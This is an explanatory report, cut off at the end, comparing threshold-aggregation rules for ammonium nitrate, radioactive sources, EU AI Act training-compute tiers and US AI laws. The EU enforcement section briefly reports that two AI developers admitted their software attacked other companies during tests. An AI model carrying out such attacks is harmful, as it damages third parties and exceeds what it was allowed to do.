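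The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the EPA list fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate at an appropriate threshold quantity, with a method for estimating the effects of an explosion. It recommended that OSHA either add the substance to its own list or strengthen its explosives standard to require sprinklers, ban combustible materials in new buildings and bins, and set distances between nitrate and other hazards. The second option would depend less on each company's ability to analyse its own hazards.

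Other recommendations dealt with firefighter training and insurers' inspections. The Board had found 19 other Texas facilities with more than 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. As The Texas Tribune (2016) noted, the Board has no enforcement authority and can only recommend changes.

In 2015 OSHA issued a memorandum that narrowed its retail exemption. By the fertiliser industry's count, the change would have ended the exemption for more than 3,800 facilities. A federal appeals court struck down the memorandum in 2016 because OSHA had not followed the formal procedure for issuing a new standard.

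According to the EPA, it tightened its chemical accident rules in 2017, rescinded or modified some of the changes in 2019 and restored many of them in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 amendments, and in February 2026 it proposed to cut them back. *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026) lists the affected duties, which include analysing safer technologies, hiring outside auditors and sharing information with the public. The EPA wants to remove duplication with OSHA's standard. The environmental law group Earthjustice objects that the proposal would undo or weaken nearly all the protections added in 2024.

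The comment period had closed by August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later that year. The dispute is mostly about what covered sites must do. In July 2026, *§ 68.115 Threshold determination* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, still based coverage on the quantity of a substance in a process.

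The 2024 amendments did not add ammonium nitrate to the EPA's list. Unless a later final rule added it, it almost certainly remains unlisted, and there is no sign that OSHA has added it to its own list either.

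## Adding up radioactive sources kept in one place

American chemical rules count tanks together if one accident could involve them all. Similarly, American security rules for the radioactive sources used in industry and medicine add together all the sources a thief could reach by getting past a single barrier.

A radioactive source is a piece of radioactive material, usually sealed in a capsule, that people use for its radiation. Level gauges use a source to measure how full a tank is by how much radiation passes through it, and industrial radiography devices use one to take pictures of welds to find cracks. The basic measure of a source is its activity, the number of atoms that decay each second. One terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays per second.

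### Dividing activity by a danger value

Activity alone is a poor guide to danger because different radionuclides (kinds of radioactive atom) give off different radiation and behave differently in the body. *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out a way to compare them. It lists an activity of 0.037 TBq for both a typical krypton-85 thickness gauge and a typical cobalt-60 blast-furnace gauge, but by the guide's measure the cobalt source is 1,000 times as dangerous.

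The guide gives each radionuclide a D-value ("D" for dangerous), the activity at which an uncontrolled source could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that reduces their quality of life. The IAEA considered two sets of scenarios. In one, a person carries the unshielded source in the hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days to weeks in a room with it. In the other, a fire or similar event disperses the material, and people inhale it, swallow it or get it on their skin. The IAEA calculated the activity that would produce a specified dose in each case and used the lower figure as the D-value.

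The D-values in the guide range from 0.02 TBq for californium-252 to 2,000 TBq for tritium, a 100,000-fold difference. Dividing a source's activity (A) by the D-value of its radionuclide gives a ratio that means roughly the same for every radionuclide. The IAEA uses this ratio to sort sources into five categories:

| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Danger from the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
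| 1 | 1,000 or more | Sterilisation plants, radiotherapy machines | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to below 1,000 | Industrial radiography devices | Could be fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to below 10 | High-activity industrial gauges | Permanent injury within hours, but death unlikely |
| 4 | 0.01 to below 1 | Other industrial gauges, bone scanners | Permanent injury very unlikely |
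| 5 | Below 0.01, but above exempt amounts | Some laboratory analysers | No permanent injury |

The last column leaves out cancers that might develop years later. The IAEA left cancer risk out of its D-value calculations, though it notes that sources in the more dangerous categories will generally pose a higher cancer risk too.

Only the boundaries at 1 and 10 follow from the calculation. At a ratio of 1, a source's activity equals its D-value, and a source ten times as strong could give a life-threatening dose in a fairly short time. The IAEA set the boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 from operating experience, lessons from accidents and professional judgement. Without the boundary at 1,000, some very strong sources would have shared a category with much weaker ones used in cancer treatment.

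The IAEA also adjusts some categories for the way people use a source. It puts all radioisotope generators, which power remote equipment, in Category 1, although the weakest in its data has a ratio of only 17. These generators often stand unsupervised and may contain large amounts of plutonium or strontium. A typical americium source for surveying boreholes has a ratio of 12, which would put it in Category 2, but the guide recommends the lower-risk Category 3.

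### The sum of ratios

The categories in the guide are for single sources. If several are close together, for instance in the same room or storage enclosure, the IAEA suggests that the regulator may add up their ratios and categorise them as a group:

combined A/D = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

This is the same method as the Seveso Directive's sum of fractions, but with D-values instead of tonnages. The group's category depends only on the total.

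Suppose a factory takes four level gauges out of service and locks them in a storeroom. Three contain caesium-137 and one contains cobalt-60. According to the IAEA's data, a typical level gauge of either kind has an activity of 0.185 TBq (5 curies). The D-values are 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60.

| Sources | Total activity (TBq) | D-value (TBq) | A/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three caesium-137 gauges | 0.555 | 0.1 | 5.55 |
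| One cobalt-60 gauge | 0.185 | 0.03 | 6.17 |
| All four | | | 11.72 |

Each gauge on its own is in Category 3, with a ratio of about 1.9 for caesium or 6.2 for cobalt. Their ratios add up to more than 10, so the storeroom is in Category 2. The cobalt gauge accounts for more than half of the total, although it has a quarter of the activity.

All the category boundaries are multiples of D, so a terabecquerel of cobalt counts 3.3 times as much as one of caesium at every boundary. Under Seveso, by contrast, how much a tonne of chlorine counts relative to other poisons depends on the tier.

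The sum can mix different kinds of harm, because one radionuclide's D-value may be based on the danger of handling it and another's on the danger of inhaling it. The method is conservative in this respect. Each D-value is the lower of two figures, so the sum can never be less than the total for either kind of harm alone.

A source's activity also falls with time, whereas the amount of chlorine in a tank stays the same until someone uses it. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity in about 5.3 years and caesium-137 in about 30. If the factory left the four gauges in the storeroom, their combined ratio would drop below 10 after a little more than two years.

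The IAEA lets regulators decide whether to add sources together, and warns that factors other than the total may matter. For example, a group of sources in a manufacturer's workshop may raise different safety problems from the same group in use.

### The single-barrier test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires radioactive sources kept in one place to be added together. Its security regulation, *10 CFR Part 37*, treats material as aggregated if it is "accessible by the breach of a single physical barrier" and the total reaches a Category 2 quantity. The rule covers material in any form, including material inside devices.

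Guidance from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) on the NRC's earlier security controls gives a locked storeroom door as an example of a barrier. If opening that door gives access to all the sources, the licence holder adds them together. The total excludes sources that are not together in this sense.

The American thresholds are the IAEA's category boundaries expressed in terabecquerels (TBq). FindLaw's copy of the regulation lists the americium-241 thresholds as 0.6 TBq for Category 2 and 60 TBq for Category 1, which are 10 and 1,000 times the D-value. Part 37 does not adopt the IAEA's adjustments for how people use a source, so the typical borehole source, with 0.74 TBq of americium, is a Category 2 quantity in the United States even though the IAEA recommends Category 3.

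The Category 2 thresholds are 1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.3 TBq for cobalt-60. The sum for the four gauges is 0.555/1 + 0.185/0.3 = 1.17, which is more than 1, so Part 37 applies to the storeroom. The factory must check the background of anyone who can enter unescorted, detect and respond to unauthorised entry, and coordinate with the local police.

Part 37 does not apply below Category 2, but general radiation-protection rules do. The IAEA considers that even Category 5 sources need appropriate regulatory control. By contrast, a chemical plant below the Seveso thresholds falls outside that directive.

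### Access, site and owner

Now suppose the factory moves the cobalt gauge to a second room with its own lock, and no single barrier protects both rooms. The same firm also keeps one more cobalt gauge at a factory in another town. The result depends on what the rule adds over:

| Unit the rule adds over | Largest combined A/D | Category 2? |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 6.2 | No |
| Everything behind one barrier | 6.2 | No |
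| Everything at one site | 11.7 | Yes |
| Everything one firm owns | 17.9 | Yes |

Adding up only the sources someone could reach in one break-in suits a rule about theft, because the total is what that person could take. A site total would combine sources in separately secured rooms. An owner's total could be high for a firm with gauges at twenty factories, even though no burglar could reach them all at once.

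Separate storage does reduce the danger. A thief who gets through one door finds about half as much, measured by the ratio, as if the sources were stored together. To reach the rest, the thief must get through another barrier, which takes time and gives the factory or the police another chance to intervene.

But the factory still holds the same sources, and a second lock does little to stop an employee who has keys to both rooms. Once the quantities are below Category 2, the factory no longer has to carry out the Part 37 background check on that employee. A fire could also spread between the rooms, since a locked door may not delay it for long. The IAEA's suggestion is broader, because it gives sources in the same building as an example of sources close enough to add together.

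The single-barrier test also cannot cover small quantities that someone collects from different places, because there is nothing to add up until the sources are together. Only controls on who may buy and hold each source can address this.

The NRC can count special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, over a wider area. Another part of its regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, lets it decide that sites under a licence holder's control are close enough for their material to count together. Adding up material by access is therefore a choice the NRC made for industrial and medical sources, rather than its approach to everything it regulates.

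### The GAO's finding and the Commission's reply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in the controls on smaller sources that someone could accumulate into a more dangerous quantity. It has asked Congress to consider requiring the NRC to track all Category 3 material centrally and strengthen the checks on licences for it. In 2019, according to the NRC, the GAO also recommended extra security wherever certain Category 3 sources at a single facility add up to a higher category. Those sources would then be added up across the whole site instead of separately behind each barrier. If the rule covered the gauges in the example, splitting them between two rooms would no longer take the factory out of scope.

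Much of the disagreement is about which harms should count. The GAO wants the NRC to consider economic damage and deaths caused by evacuation, as well as injuries from radiation. Its 2019 report assumed that a large "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material, could cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs, and that about 1,500 people could die from the evacuation. D-values don't account for these harms. If contamination and panic cause most of the harm, a source that is unlikely to kill anyone directly could still be a serious hazard.

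The NRC replied in an October 2024 statement to The Washington Times (2024) that its main concerns were still prompt deaths and the direct health effects of radiation. It said existing requirements provided for the safe and secure use of sources in every category. It neither agreed nor disagreed with the GAO's report to Congress.

The NRC's position is consistent with the IAEA's categories, but the IAEA's reasons for leaving out economic harm apply less well to a single country. The IAEA left it out because nobody had developed a way to quantify and compare such effects, especially between countries, and because clean-up costs vary from one country to another. A national regulator needs an estimate only for its own territory. That estimate would be rough, but the category boundaries already depend partly on judgement.

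Cost is a stronger argument for the NRC's position. The NRC estimates that annual refresher training under Part 37 costs licence holders about $10.1 million in total, or roughly $10,500 each. Applying every Part 37 duty to Category 3 sources would be expensive for firms with one or two gauges. Checking a buyer's licence is a much smaller burden, and the case for it doesn't depend on the GAO's estimate of the damage.

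NRC staff proposed such a check in December 2022. Their draft rule would have required anyone transferring a Category 3 quantity to verify the recipient's licence, either through the NRC's online system or with the authority that issued it (Federal Register, 2024). In March 2024 the Commission said it was "unable to reach a decision", so it did not approve the rule, and the NRC formally ended the work on 2 April. In 2025 the GAO still listed its recommendation on verifying Category 3 licences as open.

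### Proposed changes in 2026

The NRC has since proposed loosening the duties on larger quantities. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), published in April, follows an order from President Trump to revise the agency's regulations. The proposed rule would affect about 960 licence holders, about 700 of whom are authorised to hold Category 2 quantities but not Category 1. The NRC expects it to save about $112 million over ten years.

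Licence holders would have to provide security training and coordinate with the police at least every three years instead of every year, or sooner after certain changes. The NRC would also stop requiring them to repeat background investigations every ten years. It says no repeat investigation since 2013 has led a licence holder to withdraw someone's access.

Another proposal would end the weekly check that Category 2 material is still there. The NRC reasons that workers handle many of these sources, such as radiography devices, daily and would soon notice a loss. This is reasonable for radiography devices, but the argument is weaker for a store of old gauges that reaches Category 2 only as a group, because workers may have no reason to handle them for months. The NRC would still require licence holders to monitor for unauthorised entry and removal.

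None of the changes the NRC lists would alter the single-barrier test or the thresholds. The public could comment until 11 May. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that, as of September, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027. The existing duties remain in force until a final rule takes effect.

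## The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into tiers by training compute, much as the Seveso Directive sorts industrial sites by tonnage. General-purpose models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, wherever the company is based.

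The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules lists some basic duties for all providers. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A provider that gives a model away under an open-source licence and publishes its parameters is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

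The upper tier consists of models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties apply to open-source models too. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

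IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act can still apply to a model that a company keeps internal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

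### The 10^23 indicator

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, so the guidelines provide one. A model probably qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

The figure comes from one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs), which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general enough. The Commission preferred compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Using compute instead of parameter count changes the result for some models. Of the Commission's two examples in the first section, the model with 3.8 billion parameters is below the indicator, and the one with 600 million is above it.

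A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is above the indicator, but it is not a general-purpose model if it can do nothing else. A model below the indicator still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission's April 2025 draft had set the figure at 10^22 (Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research. The lower tier is still fairly large. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be above it.

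### The test in Article 51

Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute above 10^25 FLOP is therefore evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, and a provider can contest the presumption. Seveso's quantity thresholds are stricter. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and its operator cannot avoid that classification by arguing that the chlorine is unlikely to hurt anyone.

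The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model above 10^25 FLOP can therefore stop being high-impact because competitors have released better ones, even though its own abilities haven't changed. This is a strange way to define a hazard, since a chlorine tank is no safer after another company builds a bigger one, but it makes some sense if people learn to defend themselves against what older models can do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions "potential societal adaptation" as one reason the group of covered models may change.

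### What goes into the total

Providers must generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of training compute usually include only the final pre-training run, so a model's total under the Act may be higher than the figure outsiders quote.

Suppose a developer makes a model and spends the following amounts of computation on it:

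| Computation | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private training data | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning (further training) before release | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| More training by the same developer after release | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a parent model that this one imitates | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | 2 × 10^23 | No |
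| Safety testing | 1 × 10^23 | No |
| Answering users' questions | 3 × 10^25 | No |

At release the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold. The later training brings it to 1.05 × 10^25, because under the guidelines everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore has to keep adding to the same total after release rather than restart the count with each update.

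The computation used to generate training data does not count if the data are publicly accessible, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. On a literal reading, the developer in the example could publish its generated data and bring the total back down to 9.5 × 10^24 without changing the model.

Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation at inference. The guidelines make the first three harder because the total includes the earlier training of any parameters the new model starts from. They don't address the fourth because the total excludes computation used to answer questions.

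### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because providers book their processors well in advance, the guidelines say they should estimate the total before the main training run begins, which means the Commission can be notified before the model exists. Providers give the estimate to two significant figures in the notification and explain how they calculated it.

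The Commission depends heavily on the developer's own figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor processors, reports that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on self-reported compute and that none has an independent technical means of checking it. Seveso operators also report their own stocks, but an inspector can check those by looking in the tank.

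A provider may send arguments with its notification that the model should, exceptionally, stay out of the upper tier. This usually means using actual or forecast test results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and has mediocre test results has a much better case than one whose model used 10^26 FLOP.

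The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Chemical safety makes a similar distinction between hazard and risk, since a good valve does not reduce the amount of chemical in the tank. Safeguards still help the provider meet its duties once the model is covered.

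The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider, which must then notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the test.

### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can also move a model into the upper tier by decision, whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under Article 90, it can send an alert, with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51.

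For such a decision, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria are the effect of the model's reach on the EU market and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on that market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

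The business-user figure allows the law to respond to widespread use, which training compute does not measure. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has the same compute total whether it has ten customers or ten million. Reaching the business-user figure does not automatically put a model in the upper tier, because the Commission still has to make that decision.

Designation is slower than the presumption because the provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. By then, the model may have been in use for months. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify it, the duties apply from the date the model met the test, and the Commission may fine the provider.

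Capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can go unnoticed. In principle, a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities however little compute it used, and its provider has the upper-tier duties even if the Commission has not designated the model. But the guidelines currently require notification only when a model reaches a compute threshold. If a provider has trained an equally capable model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission or the panel has to discover it, much as American regulators had to find small chemical sites before they could enforce the general duty clause.

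Outsiders may also find it hard to follow the procedure. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to business secrecy. A designated model should eventually appear there, but outsiders might be able to infer a successful rebuttal only from a large model's absence. The guidelines commit the Commission to giving the provider reasons for its decision on a rebuttal, but not to publishing them.

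### When another company modifies a model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. If the modifier does not know the original model's total training computation and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

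Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is in the upper tier. A second company, working independently, trains all its parameters on more data:

| Extra tokens | Extra compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Is the second company a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
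| 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10% | No |
| 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 30% | No, if it knows the original total |
| 7 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 35% | Yes |

In the last case, the second company must notify the Commission and has all the upper-tier duties for the modified model. In the middle case, it would also be a provider if it could not find out or estimate the original total, because 3.6 × 10^24 is more than a third of 10^25. If the model had been in the lower tier before and after modification, a new provider would only have to document its changes and the data it used.

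The Commission admits that few modifications currently use this much computation. It chose a high threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That reason is less convincing when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the model above, they add 75% of the original total together, but none becomes a provider under the indicator because each adds only 25%.

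A modified model can also cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone clearly being responsible for it as a model with systemic risk. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company modifies it using another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the second company has used only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third indicator for treating it as a provider, and the first company's own version is still below the threshold. This can happen only when the original compute is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding up to a third to a smaller model cannot take it over 10^25. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indicator.

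### Separate models, copies and combined systems

The AI Act adds together the stages in making one model. It does not add separate models, even if one company owns them and runs them in the same building. Suppose a developer has four models, each trained independently with 4 × 10^24 FLOP:

| What the developer does | Compute total under the Act (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the four models separately | 4 × 10^24 each | No |
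| Merges their parameters into one model | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Has all four answer, then picks the best answer | 4 × 10^24 each | No |
| Runs 100,000 copies of one of them | 4 × 10^24 | No |

The difference between the second and third rows resembles a distinction in the American rule on butane and propane, which counts the two gases together when they are mixed but separately when they are in connected vessels. Four models that check one another's answers might well be more capable than a merged model, which can be worse than its parts. The Act's compute rule depends on whether the parameters end up in one model, but that is a poor guide to which arrangement is more dangerous.

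Counting unrelated models separately is reasonable. A translation model and an image generator do not become more dangerous because the same company sells both, and adding their compute together would mostly measure the company's size. The case for adding compute is stronger when a product uses several models together, or when many copies of one model work on the same task. The Act has other rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models, but these rules depend mainly on a system's purpose and include no compute total for the whole system.

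Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider must look beyond the training total and assess risks from the model's use as well as its development. These could include risks from many copies acting together. Similarly, a Seveso safety report can examine a small chlorine shed that hardly affected the site's tier. In both cases, this scrutiny depends on something else having brought the provider or operator into scope.

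### How many models are above the line

About 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval), with a median of 165.

They first forecast the growth of the world's total AI computation. They used two estimates, 3.4-fold a year based on the supply of chips and the share used for AI, and 6.3-fold based on the historical record for training. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that training publicly released models would take 40% of total AI computation in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training share among models of different sizes in roughly the same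 proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90% of training computation went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

If the number of models grew at a steady rate from 30 to the median forecast, it would reach about 60 by October 2026. The low and high ends of the forecast range give about 50 and 80. These figures are interpolated rather than counted, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models to rise each year instead of staying steady.

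The number of models with upper-tier duties could be lower than forecast, because the count includes models that nobody offers in the EU and some image and video models that may not be general-purpose. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The number could instead be higher, because the forecast leaves out modified models and its main data source covers only models that are notable for reasons such as cost, use or performance. Kumar and Manning think this makes their median more likely to be too low, especially for models far smaller than the largest.

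Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without the full legislative process needed to change most Seveso quantities. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

The Act has no formula for updating the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's survey of hardware. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this tenfold increase would still leave 81 models covered by the end of 2028, about half the number above 10^25.

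They also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. They expect that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed one, and it would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold. A model with a dangerous ability could also drop out of coverage even though the ability was no less dangerous.

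Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that improvements in language-model algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that rate continued for 27 months, a developer could match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model with about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would therefore have to raise the threshold if it wanted to pick out only the leading models, but lower it to keep covering a fixed level of ability.

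### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

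The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

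Mondaq puts the number of copyright requests alone at more than 30. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said instead that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright ones. Her numbers fit better with the total of more than 30 companies in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

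Both American companies had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

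Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies by 11 October, and noted that a request for information does not establish a violation. If a reply is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Virkkunen told reporters that such evaluations needed considerable expertise and enough time, and were becoming harder as models advanced. The Commission had therefore sent companies guidance on outside evaluations along with its questions.

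## American AI laws that combine compute with the size of the developer

The EU AI Act applies the same compute threshold to developers of every size. California, New York and Illinois also use a training compute threshold, set ten times higher, but they reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. American lawmakers adopted this combination after two earlier attempts, a presidential order that lasted 15 months and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

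### Executive Order 14110 and its three thresholds

President Biden signed the order in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, including how they protected the models and what safety tests had found. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is the official text. Its thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set others:

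| What the order counted | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training compute of any model | 10^26 operations |
| Training compute of a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 operations |
| Speed of a computing cluster in one data centre | 10^20 operations per second |

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for the units of DNA or proteins. A model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin even if it is far smaller than a chatbot. The order therefore set a threshold 1,000 times lower for these models because their hazard is more concentrated, much as the Seveso Directive sets a far lower threshold for methyl isocyanate than for very toxic substances in general.

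The order's lower threshold covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it could miss models trained on mixed data. If a developer trained a general model with 6 × 10^25 operations and spent 30% of them on biological sequences, the biological part alone would be 180 times the lower threshold. But neither threshold would apply, because the model's total would be below 10^26 and biology would not be its main data. The order had no equivalent of the Seveso sum of fractions to deal with mixtures.

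The cluster threshold was the most similar to a threshold for tonnage on a site, because it counted equipment in one place regardless of which models the owner trained there. A cluster at the threshold would need about 320,000 A100 processors. At full theoretical speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days and reach the biological threshold of 10^23 in about 17 minutes. A cluster of only 320 A100s could reach the biological threshold in 12 days, so monitoring the largest data centres would not have revealed who was training biological models.

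President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a working paper that discusses the revocation, Caputo (2025) gives a separate reason to doubt such rules: developers seem to be relying less on ever-larger pre-training runs.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, as well as versions that another company had spent $10 million or more on. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

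Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that legislators added the $100 million test to answer the common criticism that a compute threshold alone would cover more and more models behind the frontier as computation became cheaper. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price halves every two years, the same sum buys 2.9 × 10^26 after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four, so the effective compute threshold would have risen without new legislation.

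That suits a law aimed at the most expensive models of the time. It suits a fixed danger less well, because the law would stop covering models with a given harmful ability as they became cheap enough for more people to build.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also thought the bill covered too much. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his complaint that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used the system where mistakes were dangerous.

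Newsom's point about small models is sound, but it is a better argument for adding a threshold, like the one for biological models in Biden's order, than for having no law. The law he signed a year later doesn't cover small specialised models either. Its preamble states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and leaves them to later legislation.

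### One definition in three states

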